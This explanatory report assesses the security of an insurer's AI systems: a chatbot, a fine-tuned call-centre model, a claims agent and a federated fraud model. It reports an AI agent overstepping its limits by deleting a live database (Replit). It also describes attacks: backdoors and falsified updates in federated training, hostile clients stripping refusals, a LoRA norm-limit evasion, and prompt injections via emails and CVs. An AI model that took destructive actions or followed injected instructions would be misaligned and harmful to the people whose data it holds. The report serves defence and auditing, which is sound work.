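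*RoFL* (2021) avoids part of this choice with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each client proves that its hidden update is within the norm limit, and the server rejects any update without a valid proof. This stops a single client from replacing the model in one round, but some attacks still work under the limit. In the example, the engineer could get 2.2 but not 3.0.

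Computing a median or Krum on hidden updates is harder, because the server has to sort or compare numbers it can't read. Researchers have built private versions of some robust rules, including Multi-Krum. *PRoVeFL* (2026) argues that such schemes often have high overhead, depend on weaker trust assumptions or limit only the norm of updates. It proposes fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) mentions earlier work that instead runs the robust rule inside secure hardware such as Intel's SGX.

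Computation should be less of a problem for the insurers than for a phone company. Krum compares every pair of updates, so 5,000 phones require about 12.5 million comparisons, while ten insurers require only 45. The fraud model is also far smaller than a language model. A sensible minimum for these insurers would be a limit on the norm of each update, with proofs that the updates comply.

### Millions of phones and ten companies

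Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger of poisoning. Many papers assume that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the clients. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, controlling 25% would mean breaking into 250 million phones. Shejwalkar's group considers it realistic for an attacker to control at most 0.1% of clients when poisoning data and 0.01% when sending falsified updates.

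At those rates, the best attacks they could find or design lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point when the server used a norm limit, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. A simple norm limit protected the model about as well as the more complicated rules. Even plain averaging often held up, because the server picks few clients in each round. In their handwriting test, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients per round. An attacker controlling 0.01% of the clients would have about three, and so would take part in only about one round in 230.

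This is good evidence that a stranger with a few hacked phones can't easily ruin a model used by millions, but weaker evidence about plain averaging. The paper gives the drop in accuracy on the handwriting task as 2 percentage points in one place and 10 in another. The researchers also scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached, so a model that an attacker ruined late in training could still score well.

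They studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, which excludes the engineer's backdoor. With that backdoor, the fraud model could miss one clinic's false claims and still keep its overall accuracy.

The insurers' situation also differs from Gboard's. One dishonest insurer takes part in every round and makes up 10% of the clients, a thousand times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for falsified updates. But nobody can create a thousand fake insurers, and each member has signed a contract and can be sued.

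Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that falsified updates are impractical in a consortium of companies, because an outsider would have to break into a company with professionally maintained software and stay there, and a member would risk a lawsuit or prosecution. They therefore tested only poisoned data supplied by the companies' customers, which had no effect even with plain averaging of the updates. Their argument may be right, but they didn't test falsified updates.

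The argument is weakest for an insider. The engineer already has access to the training program and doesn't need his company's consent. The threat of a lawsuit deters him only if the other insurers can find out who sent the bad update, which secure aggregation hides. He has easier ways to help the clinic, such as approving its claims himself, but these would defraud only one insurer instead of ten.

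The insurers can look for the attacker's backdoor by comparing the old and new models' scores for each clinic. If one clinic's scores fall while the others' stay the same, the insurers should find out why. This is easier than searching a language model for an unknown trigger phrase, because claims contain a limited number of clinic and treatment codes. The check could still miss a trigger that combines several codes.

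### Loss of refusals in jointly trained language models

If the insurers later trained a call-centre model together, a dishonest member could try to weaken the model's refusals just by training its own copy on harmful requests paired with helpful answers.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with ten clients, each holding 500 examples. With no hostile clients, a classifier judged 75.8% of the model's answers to harmful requests as safe. This fell to 20.8% with two hostile clients and 7.7% with five. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) earlier found a similar effect with three hostile clients out of ten. That study used a Llama 2 model without safety training, so the hostile clients kept it from learning to refuse, rather than removing refusals it had already learned.

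Neither team tested an attack with only one hostile client. One hostile client in ten has half the influence of two, so it would probably do less damage, but the results don't show how much less. The nearest evidence concerns the opposite attack, in which hostile clients teach a model to refuse a harmless topic. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the model refused less than 10% of the time when 10% of clients were hostile.

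The robust rules barely helped against three hostile clients. The table gives the percentage of answers that the classifier judged safe.

| Method | Ye and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Tao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no hostile clients | 66.2% | 75.8% |
| Average | 26.0% | 14.8% |
| Median | 23.9% | – |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4% | 11.4% |
| Krum (Ye), Multi-Krum (Tao) | 27.9% | 20.6% |
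| Further safety training by the server | 84.2% | – |
| Trained detector of hostile updates | – | 77.1% |

Ye and colleagues explain that training a model to answer harmful requests is much like training it to answer ordinary ones, since both reward direct, detailed replies. Updates from malicious participants therefore resemble those from honest ones.

The tests also put the rules at an unusual disadvantage, because the server picked only three of the ten clients in each round. With three updates, Krum's guarantee doesn't hold if even one client is hostile. Hostile clients would have outnumbered honest ones in about 18% of rounds, and no majority rule can work in those rounds. The rules might do better if all ten insurers took part every time, but they would still have trouble with updates that look alike.

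Tao and colleagues' detector does distinguish honest updates from hostile ones. It is a simple classifier, trained beforehand on labelled examples of both, that examines changes in the adapter's first layer. But the hostile training examples came from the same datasets as the test attacks, and the attackers didn't try to evade it. The detector also needs retraining for each base model and has to read every client's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

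Ye and colleagues' repair is more practical for the insurers. After the last round, the server trains the combined model on 1,000 examples, a mix of refusals and ordinary answers. The repair needs only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation. It may not remove a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because safety training often leaves such backdoors in place.

Joint adapter training has another weak point, because some servers combine each of the two LoRA matrices separately across participants and then multiply the results. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) studies attackers who exploit this. Limiting the norm of each matrix doesn't directly limit the norm of their product. If an attacker doubles every number in both matrices, the product is four times as large.

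An honest insurer could also accidentally damage the model if its transcripts contain unsafe answers. *FedDetox* (2026) has each client filter its own data before training, though a hostile client would switch the filter off. In a test on a small Qwen model without safety training, filtering reduced the attack success rate to 15.8%, close to the result with clean data.

All of these attacks took place in experiments. None of the papers documents anyone poisoning a federated model in real use, not even Shejwalkar and colleagues' paper on production systems. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but a consortium that used secure aggregation and checked only overall accuracy might never notice one.

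## Where general enterprise security policies fall short

Most large companies have a security policy that lists the safeguards, or controls, every computer system must have. The insurer wrote its policy for databases, email and staff laptops before it had any AI, and now has to decide whether it is enough for its four AI systems.

A policy misses a risk if a company can meet every requirement and the attack still works. In the case of the invoice with a hidden request for other patients' diagnoses, an auditor could confirm that the claims agent has its own account with only the rights its job requires, that a scanner checks incoming mail and that a log records every action. The insurer would pass the audit, and the agent could still send out the diagnoses. Replit's agent, by contrast, was able to delete the database because it could change live data while doing development work, which many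 ordinary policies forbid.

### Access control

An access check tests whether the account that made a request has permission. It relies on the request reflecting what the account's owner wants. This is nearly always true when a clerk types the request, unless someone has stolen her password. It is also true for the chatbot if each lookup uses the member's own login.

It doesn't hold for the claims agent, which may be following instructions in a stranger's email. Narrow access rights still limit the loss, but the check no longer ensures that only authorized people can see a record.

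Access control also needs a distinct object to protect. The insurer can restrict access to a folder of transcripts, but it can't separately restrict what an adapter has learned from one call. In the fraud consortium, access control keeps outsiders off the server, but it doesn't stop a dishonest member from sending corrupt updates, because members already have permission to send updates.

### Input validation and data-loss prevention

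Input validation rejects anything that doesn't fit a description of acceptable input. It works well on the claims that go into the fraud model, where dates must be valid, amounts must be positive and treatment codes must be on the official list. There is no such description for emails, because a request like "Please send the other patients' details" is ordinary English whether a clinic with a good reason or a thief sends it. Poisoned training examples can also be as well formed as clean ones.

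Validation becomes useful again once the model produces a tool request, because the request has fields that software can check. The insurer's software can require that the claim number belongs to the sender and that the outgoing address is already on the claim. The server in a federated system can also check that an update has the right number of values and isn't too large, though a falsified update can pass both tests.

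Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing traffic for sensitive material, such as text in the format of a policy number. It works well only if that material keeps a recognisable form and most legitimate traffic doesn't contain it. Suppose the claims agent sends 2,000 legitimate emails a day, and 1,200 of them mention a diagnosis. If an attacker gets the agent to send one more email containing a stolen diagnosis, a filter that holds every message with a diagnosis gives the clerks 1,201 messages to check. If only 20 of the legitimate emails go to addresses that aren't on the claim, a rule that holds messages to such addresses would give the clerks 21 to check, including the theft.

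No such rule helps with federated updates. In the gradient inversion example, the client sent 1.5, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.5. A scanner looking for the claim's real values, 3, −2 and 4, would find none of them, but the server could still calculate them from the update. Blocking the update would protect the data, but it would also stop the insurer from taking part in the training.

### Change management and vulnerability scanning

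Under change management, one person proposes a change, another reviews and tests it, and the company keeps a way to undo it. Undoing a change is unusually easy with models. The insurer can restore last month's adapter by swapping a file, and the ten insurers can return to the weights from an earlier round.

Changes to a model's weights are harder to review than changes to code. A programmer can often predict the effect of an altered line of code by reading it, but nobody can do this with thousands of altered weights. Reviewing the training data isn't enough either, because fine-tuning on harmless transcripts can weaken a model's refusals. Approval has to depend on tests of the new model's behaviour, including checks for lost refusals and leaked records.

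Change management also misses any change that nobody submits for approval. The chatbot's answers change when someone edits a policy document. The agent may behave differently after it saves a note in its memory, or after an outside supplier rewrites a tool's description. The fraud model changes every round, and nine of its ten contributors work for other companies. If the group ran one round a day and approval took two weeks, each version would be 14 rounds out of date by the time it was approved.

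A vulnerability scanner compares a company's software with a list of known flaws. This works when a flaw belongs to a particular version and a patch removes it, as with the flaw in the Oct8ne chatbot's transcripts. The insurer needs such scans for all four systems, because each runs on ordinary servers and software libraries. But scanning for known versions doesn't detect a backdoor in a model, and prompt injection can't be eliminated with a patch. Testing a model for these problems gives a failure rate, such as 2% of attempts. The insurer's policy probably doesn't specify who decides whether that rate is acceptable for the model's job.

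### Logs, suppliers and deletion

A log entry usually records an account, an action and a time. That is nearly enough for a chatbot if the insurer also saves the conversation and the passages the model retrieved. For the agent, the insurer also has to save the context window. In the call-centre model's logs, the insurer can see the huge number of queries that some extraction attacks need, but a thief who has copied the adapter and base model leaves no entries there.

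In the fraud consortium, a useful log of each member's updates would conflict with secure aggregation.

Supplier review consists of questionnaires, certificates and contracts. It suits questions about a hosted model, such as how long the provider keeps conversations and how soon it must report a breach. But it relies on the supplier knowing whether its product is sound, and on the product staying the same after the review. The publisher of a base model may not know whether the training data included a few hundred poisoned web pages. The supplier of an MCP server can change a tool the day after the insurer approves it. Each of the ten insurers supplies part of the fraud model in every round, so a yearly inspection of an insurer's offices is weak evidence about the update it sends today.

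To delete a record, a company has to find every copy of it. This works for the chatbot's document search, where the insurer can remove a passage from the index. For the agent, the insurer also has to find any notes based on the record. For the call-centre model, it has to train a new adapter without the record.

Removing a member's data is harder with the federated model. Her claims influence every round in which her insurer uses them, and all ten insurers receive the result. After 100 rounds, the group could have 1,000 stored copies of the model. To remove her claims reliably, the insurers would have to go back to a model from before her claims were first used and repeat all the later rounds together. Nine of them have no direct relationship with her and would be doing this work for a competitor's customer.

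### Results for the four systems

The table rates how far each control, applied in the usual way, protects each of the insurer's systems. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Control | Claims chatbot | Call-centre model | Claims agent | Fraud model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Works if lookups use the member's login | Partly: protects the files, not memorised calls | Partly: limits the loss, not who causes it | Partly: keeps outsiders out, not dishonest members |
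| Input validation | Partly: checks length and claim numbers, not meaning | Partly: catches broken records, not poisoned ones | Fails on the text of emails | Partly: checks claims well, but not an update's honesty |
| Data-loss prevention | Partly: catches copied text, not paraphrases | Partly: catches policy numbers in drafts, not in weights | Partly: needs a rule linking recipients to claims | Fails: updates look like any other numbers |
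| Change management | Works if it covers edits to documents | Partly: needs tests of behaviour | Partly: misses memory and remote tools | Partly: allows rollback, but not review of other members' training |
| Vulnerability scanning | Partly: finds flaws in the website, not in the model | Partly: finds code in model files, not backdoors | Partly: finds flawed tools, not injections | Partly: finds flaws in the server, not altered weights |
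| Logging | Works with saved conversations | Partly: misses use of a stolen copy | Partly: needs the context window | Partly: conflicts with secure aggregation |
| Supplier review | Partly: covers data handling, not training | Partly: can't show that the base model is clean | Partly: tools can change later | Partly: contracts help if someone can trace an update |
| Deletion | Works for indexed documents | Fails without a new adapter | Partly: must include memory | Fails without retraining by all ten |

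Of the 32 cells, four are outright failures, four are outright successes, and 24 fall in between, so it is too broad to say that ordinary policies miss AI risks. All four successes are for the chatbot. In most of the 24 intermediate cells, the control protects the software and files around the model but doesn't cover what the model has learned or what a piece of text might lead it to do.

### What NIST adds to its own baseline

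SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that NIST publishes mainly for US government agencies, though many companies use it too. A companion document, SP 800-53B, selects baseline sets of these controls for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The moderate baseline is a reasonable stand-in for a good general policy.

NIST does not consider that baseline sufficient for AI, so it is writing overlays, which are standard sets of controls adapted to one kind of system. The first is for predictive AI, which includes classifiers like the insurers' fraud model. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline that assumes an organisation already has the moderate baseline in place. It works through 11 controls as examples.

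| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What the outline adds for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Separate identities for training, running and monitoring the model, with service accounts limited to specific datasets, model files and computers |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Yes | Machine-learning libraries, model settings and data pipelines join the record of approved configurations |
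| CM-4, impact analyses | Yes | Checks on the model's behaviour, because a minor change could alter it significantly |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk |
| SI-4(2), real-time monitoring | Yes | Alerts for attempts to poison or evade the model, or to extract information about it |
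| SA-11(2), threat modelling | No | Developers track threats to the model, its datasets and its tools up to deployment |
| SA-15(1), quality metrics | No | No deployment until the model meets set measures, which can include trust in the training data and resistance to known attacks |
| SA-15(8), reuse of threat information | No | Lessons from earlier AI systems feed into new ones |
| SC-5(3), denial-of-service monitoring | No | Alerts for uncontrolled queries and for runaway retraining |
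| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | No | Tests of whether someone can extract training data or model details by using the model |
| SI-3(8), detecting unauthorised commands | No | Checks of incoming data for system commands |

Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline. An organisation could therefore meet the baseline without testing whether strangers can extract its training data from the model.

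But all 11 were already in SP 800-53, and NIST kept the wording of each requirement. It rewrote the explanatory discussion for each one and, for vulnerability scanning, also specified when to scan. A longer list of candidates for the overlay includes provenance, output filtering and differential privacy, which are also in the existing catalogue. That list will probably change, since it also includes automatic voltage controls. On this evidence, the general catalogue contains many of the right controls, but the standard selection leaves some out and the standard explanations don't cover models.

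The outline can't show that the SP 800-53 catalogue is complete. NIST chose the 11 controls to illustrate its format and has asked whether AI needs controls that the catalogue lacks. It has also said it will revisit the assumption that organisations have implemented the moderate baseline. A company that hasn't would lack the controls that the overlay adds to.

Advice for predictive AI may also fail for language models. Under SI-3(8), NIST suggests parsing incoming data for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. This suits one of the outline's two use cases, in which a model predicts equipment failures from sensor readings, because a reading should be a number. In the other, a model screens job applicants' CVs. If it is a language model, an applicant can write in plain English that he should be ranked first, and a search for system commands will not detect this instruction.

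The overlay for agents comes last in NIST's planned order, after those for predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers. Two of the project's five use cases are about agents, and none are about federated training. NIST studies federated learning in a separate project on privacy technology.

The work is also behind schedule. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the date to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. On October 20, 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only a concept paper and the outline. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS that day because a September 29 executive order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Companies won't have to use the finished overlays.

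### Guidance for language models and agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, already has a list for language-model applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten entries in the August 2026 edition:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
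6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The list covers the insurer's chatbot well and its call-centre model fairly well. Excessive agency, which means giving a model too many functions, permissions or decisions of its own, applies directly to the claims agent. It rose from sixth place on the list to third. No heading covers federated training, and the insurers' fraud classifier isn't a language model anyway.

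OWASP (2025) also published a list of risks for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. The announcement highlights three: hijacking of an agent's behaviour, misuse of its tools, and abuse of its identity and privileges. The last two resemble problems that access control has always had to deal with. An ordinary policy is least likely to mention hijacking by text.

A government standard for agent identity is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. These include OAuth, which gives a program a signed digital pass in place of the user's password, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. Together they could let a claims database distinguish the agent from the clerk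 it works for.

Newer standards could restrict the pass further. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post about the same project, describes Rich Authorization Requests, which could limit a pass to a single claim instead of the whole database. Another standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, makes a program prove that it holds a secret key each time it uses the pass, so a thief who copies only the pass can't use it. Neither would stop an injected instruction from making the AI system misuse the claim that the pass covers.

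Much of the identity paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, and whether a user who is allowed to see several documents separately should also be allowed to see what an agent concludes from combining them. An ordinary access policy doesn't give the insurer clear instructions on either question.

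The proposed project would track where prompts and other inputs came from, which would help explain an agent's actions. But it excludes systems that only retrieve documents, and at first it won't cover agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a clinic's own agent that emails the insurer. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper. NIST has published a summary, is still taking comments, and plans to release a practical guide later.

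Governments have given broader advice. On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a 30-page guide, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically about agents. In a passage quoted by the newsletter TinyFish, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. They also recommend starting with lower-risk tasks, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

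For the insurer, this would mean letting the agent sort mail and draft replies for some months before it sends anything. This is sensible and resembles how companies introduce any risky system, but the reason is new, since current tests can't establish that an agent will behave.

### Old controls that nobody applied

A different explanation for security failures in AI systems is that companies don't follow their existing policies. *Back to the Future* says that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity management for decades. People share their own passwords with agents. Companies issue access keys that never expire, and anyone who finds one can use it. Agents run under employees' accounts with all of the employees' rights. Security engineers have known for years how to fix these mistakes.

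Security practitioners have similarly asked NIST to build on existing practices and identify what is new, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026). NIST itself says that organisations can manage the risk to AI systems with methods similar to those for any software.

Incident records give this view some support. For this year's list, OWASP (2026) compared its members' opinions with thousands of real incidents for the first time. Prompt injection came first in the members' vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if criminals rarely used injections because easier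 attacks still work.

A third possibility is that injections are undercounted. A hijacked agent leaves a log of permitted actions, so its owner may never learn that an injection caused the loss, or may record it only as a data disclosure. Sensitive information disclosure ranks second in the vote, and *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security software vendor Invicti, calls it the one entry where the vote and the incident data fully agree. But Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells protection for agents, says the clearest agreement is on excessive agency. Neither entry identifies a cause, since a leak could come from a clever injection or from an account with too many rights.

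There is less evidence about how many companies have the ordinary controls in place for their AI systems. NIST's post draws on public comments and conversations and gives no counts. The workshop slides mention unclear ownership of AI risk, overstretched security chiefs, and little overlap in training between security and AI staff. Keren Katz of Tenable, a security vendor, says in OWASP's 2025 announcement that companies are often exposed without realising that agents are running on their systems, but she gives no figure either. If she is right, some companies aren't applying any controls to their agents, because nobody has added them to the list of systems.

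Among the cases with known causes, well-applied ordinary controls would have stopped the Replit deletion, the cookie theft that researchers demonstrated on Lenovo's chatbot, and most of the password exposure by the coding assistant. They would not have stopped EchoLeak or the Gemini calendar attack at the point where the model followed an outsider's instructions, because Copilot and Gemini read only what their users were allowed to read. These few publicised cases can't show which kind of failure is more common.

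*Back to the Future* also concedes that an agent with strictly limited rights may still exploit a flaw or find a forgotten password that gives it more. A commenter on the post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. Handing out permanent keys is still inexcusable, but a company could follow its policy and still have either of these problems.

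The argument about unapplied controls is also mostly limited to agents and accounts. It doesn't extend to the call-centre model's memory of old calls or to claims hidden in a federated update, because a general policy has no well-established control for either. Differential privacy, which is in NIST's catalogue, comes closest, but it can greatly reduce accuracy, and ten companies are too few to use it as Google does.

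The insurer can keep its eight controls and change what its auditors ask. For the agent, they should ask which account it uses and also whose text can reach the model before it acts. For the call-centre model, they should ask which transcripts went into each adapter and how long it would take to train a replacement. For the fraud model, they should ask whether anyone could trace a bad update to the insurer that sent it. They should get that answer in writing before the next round of training.
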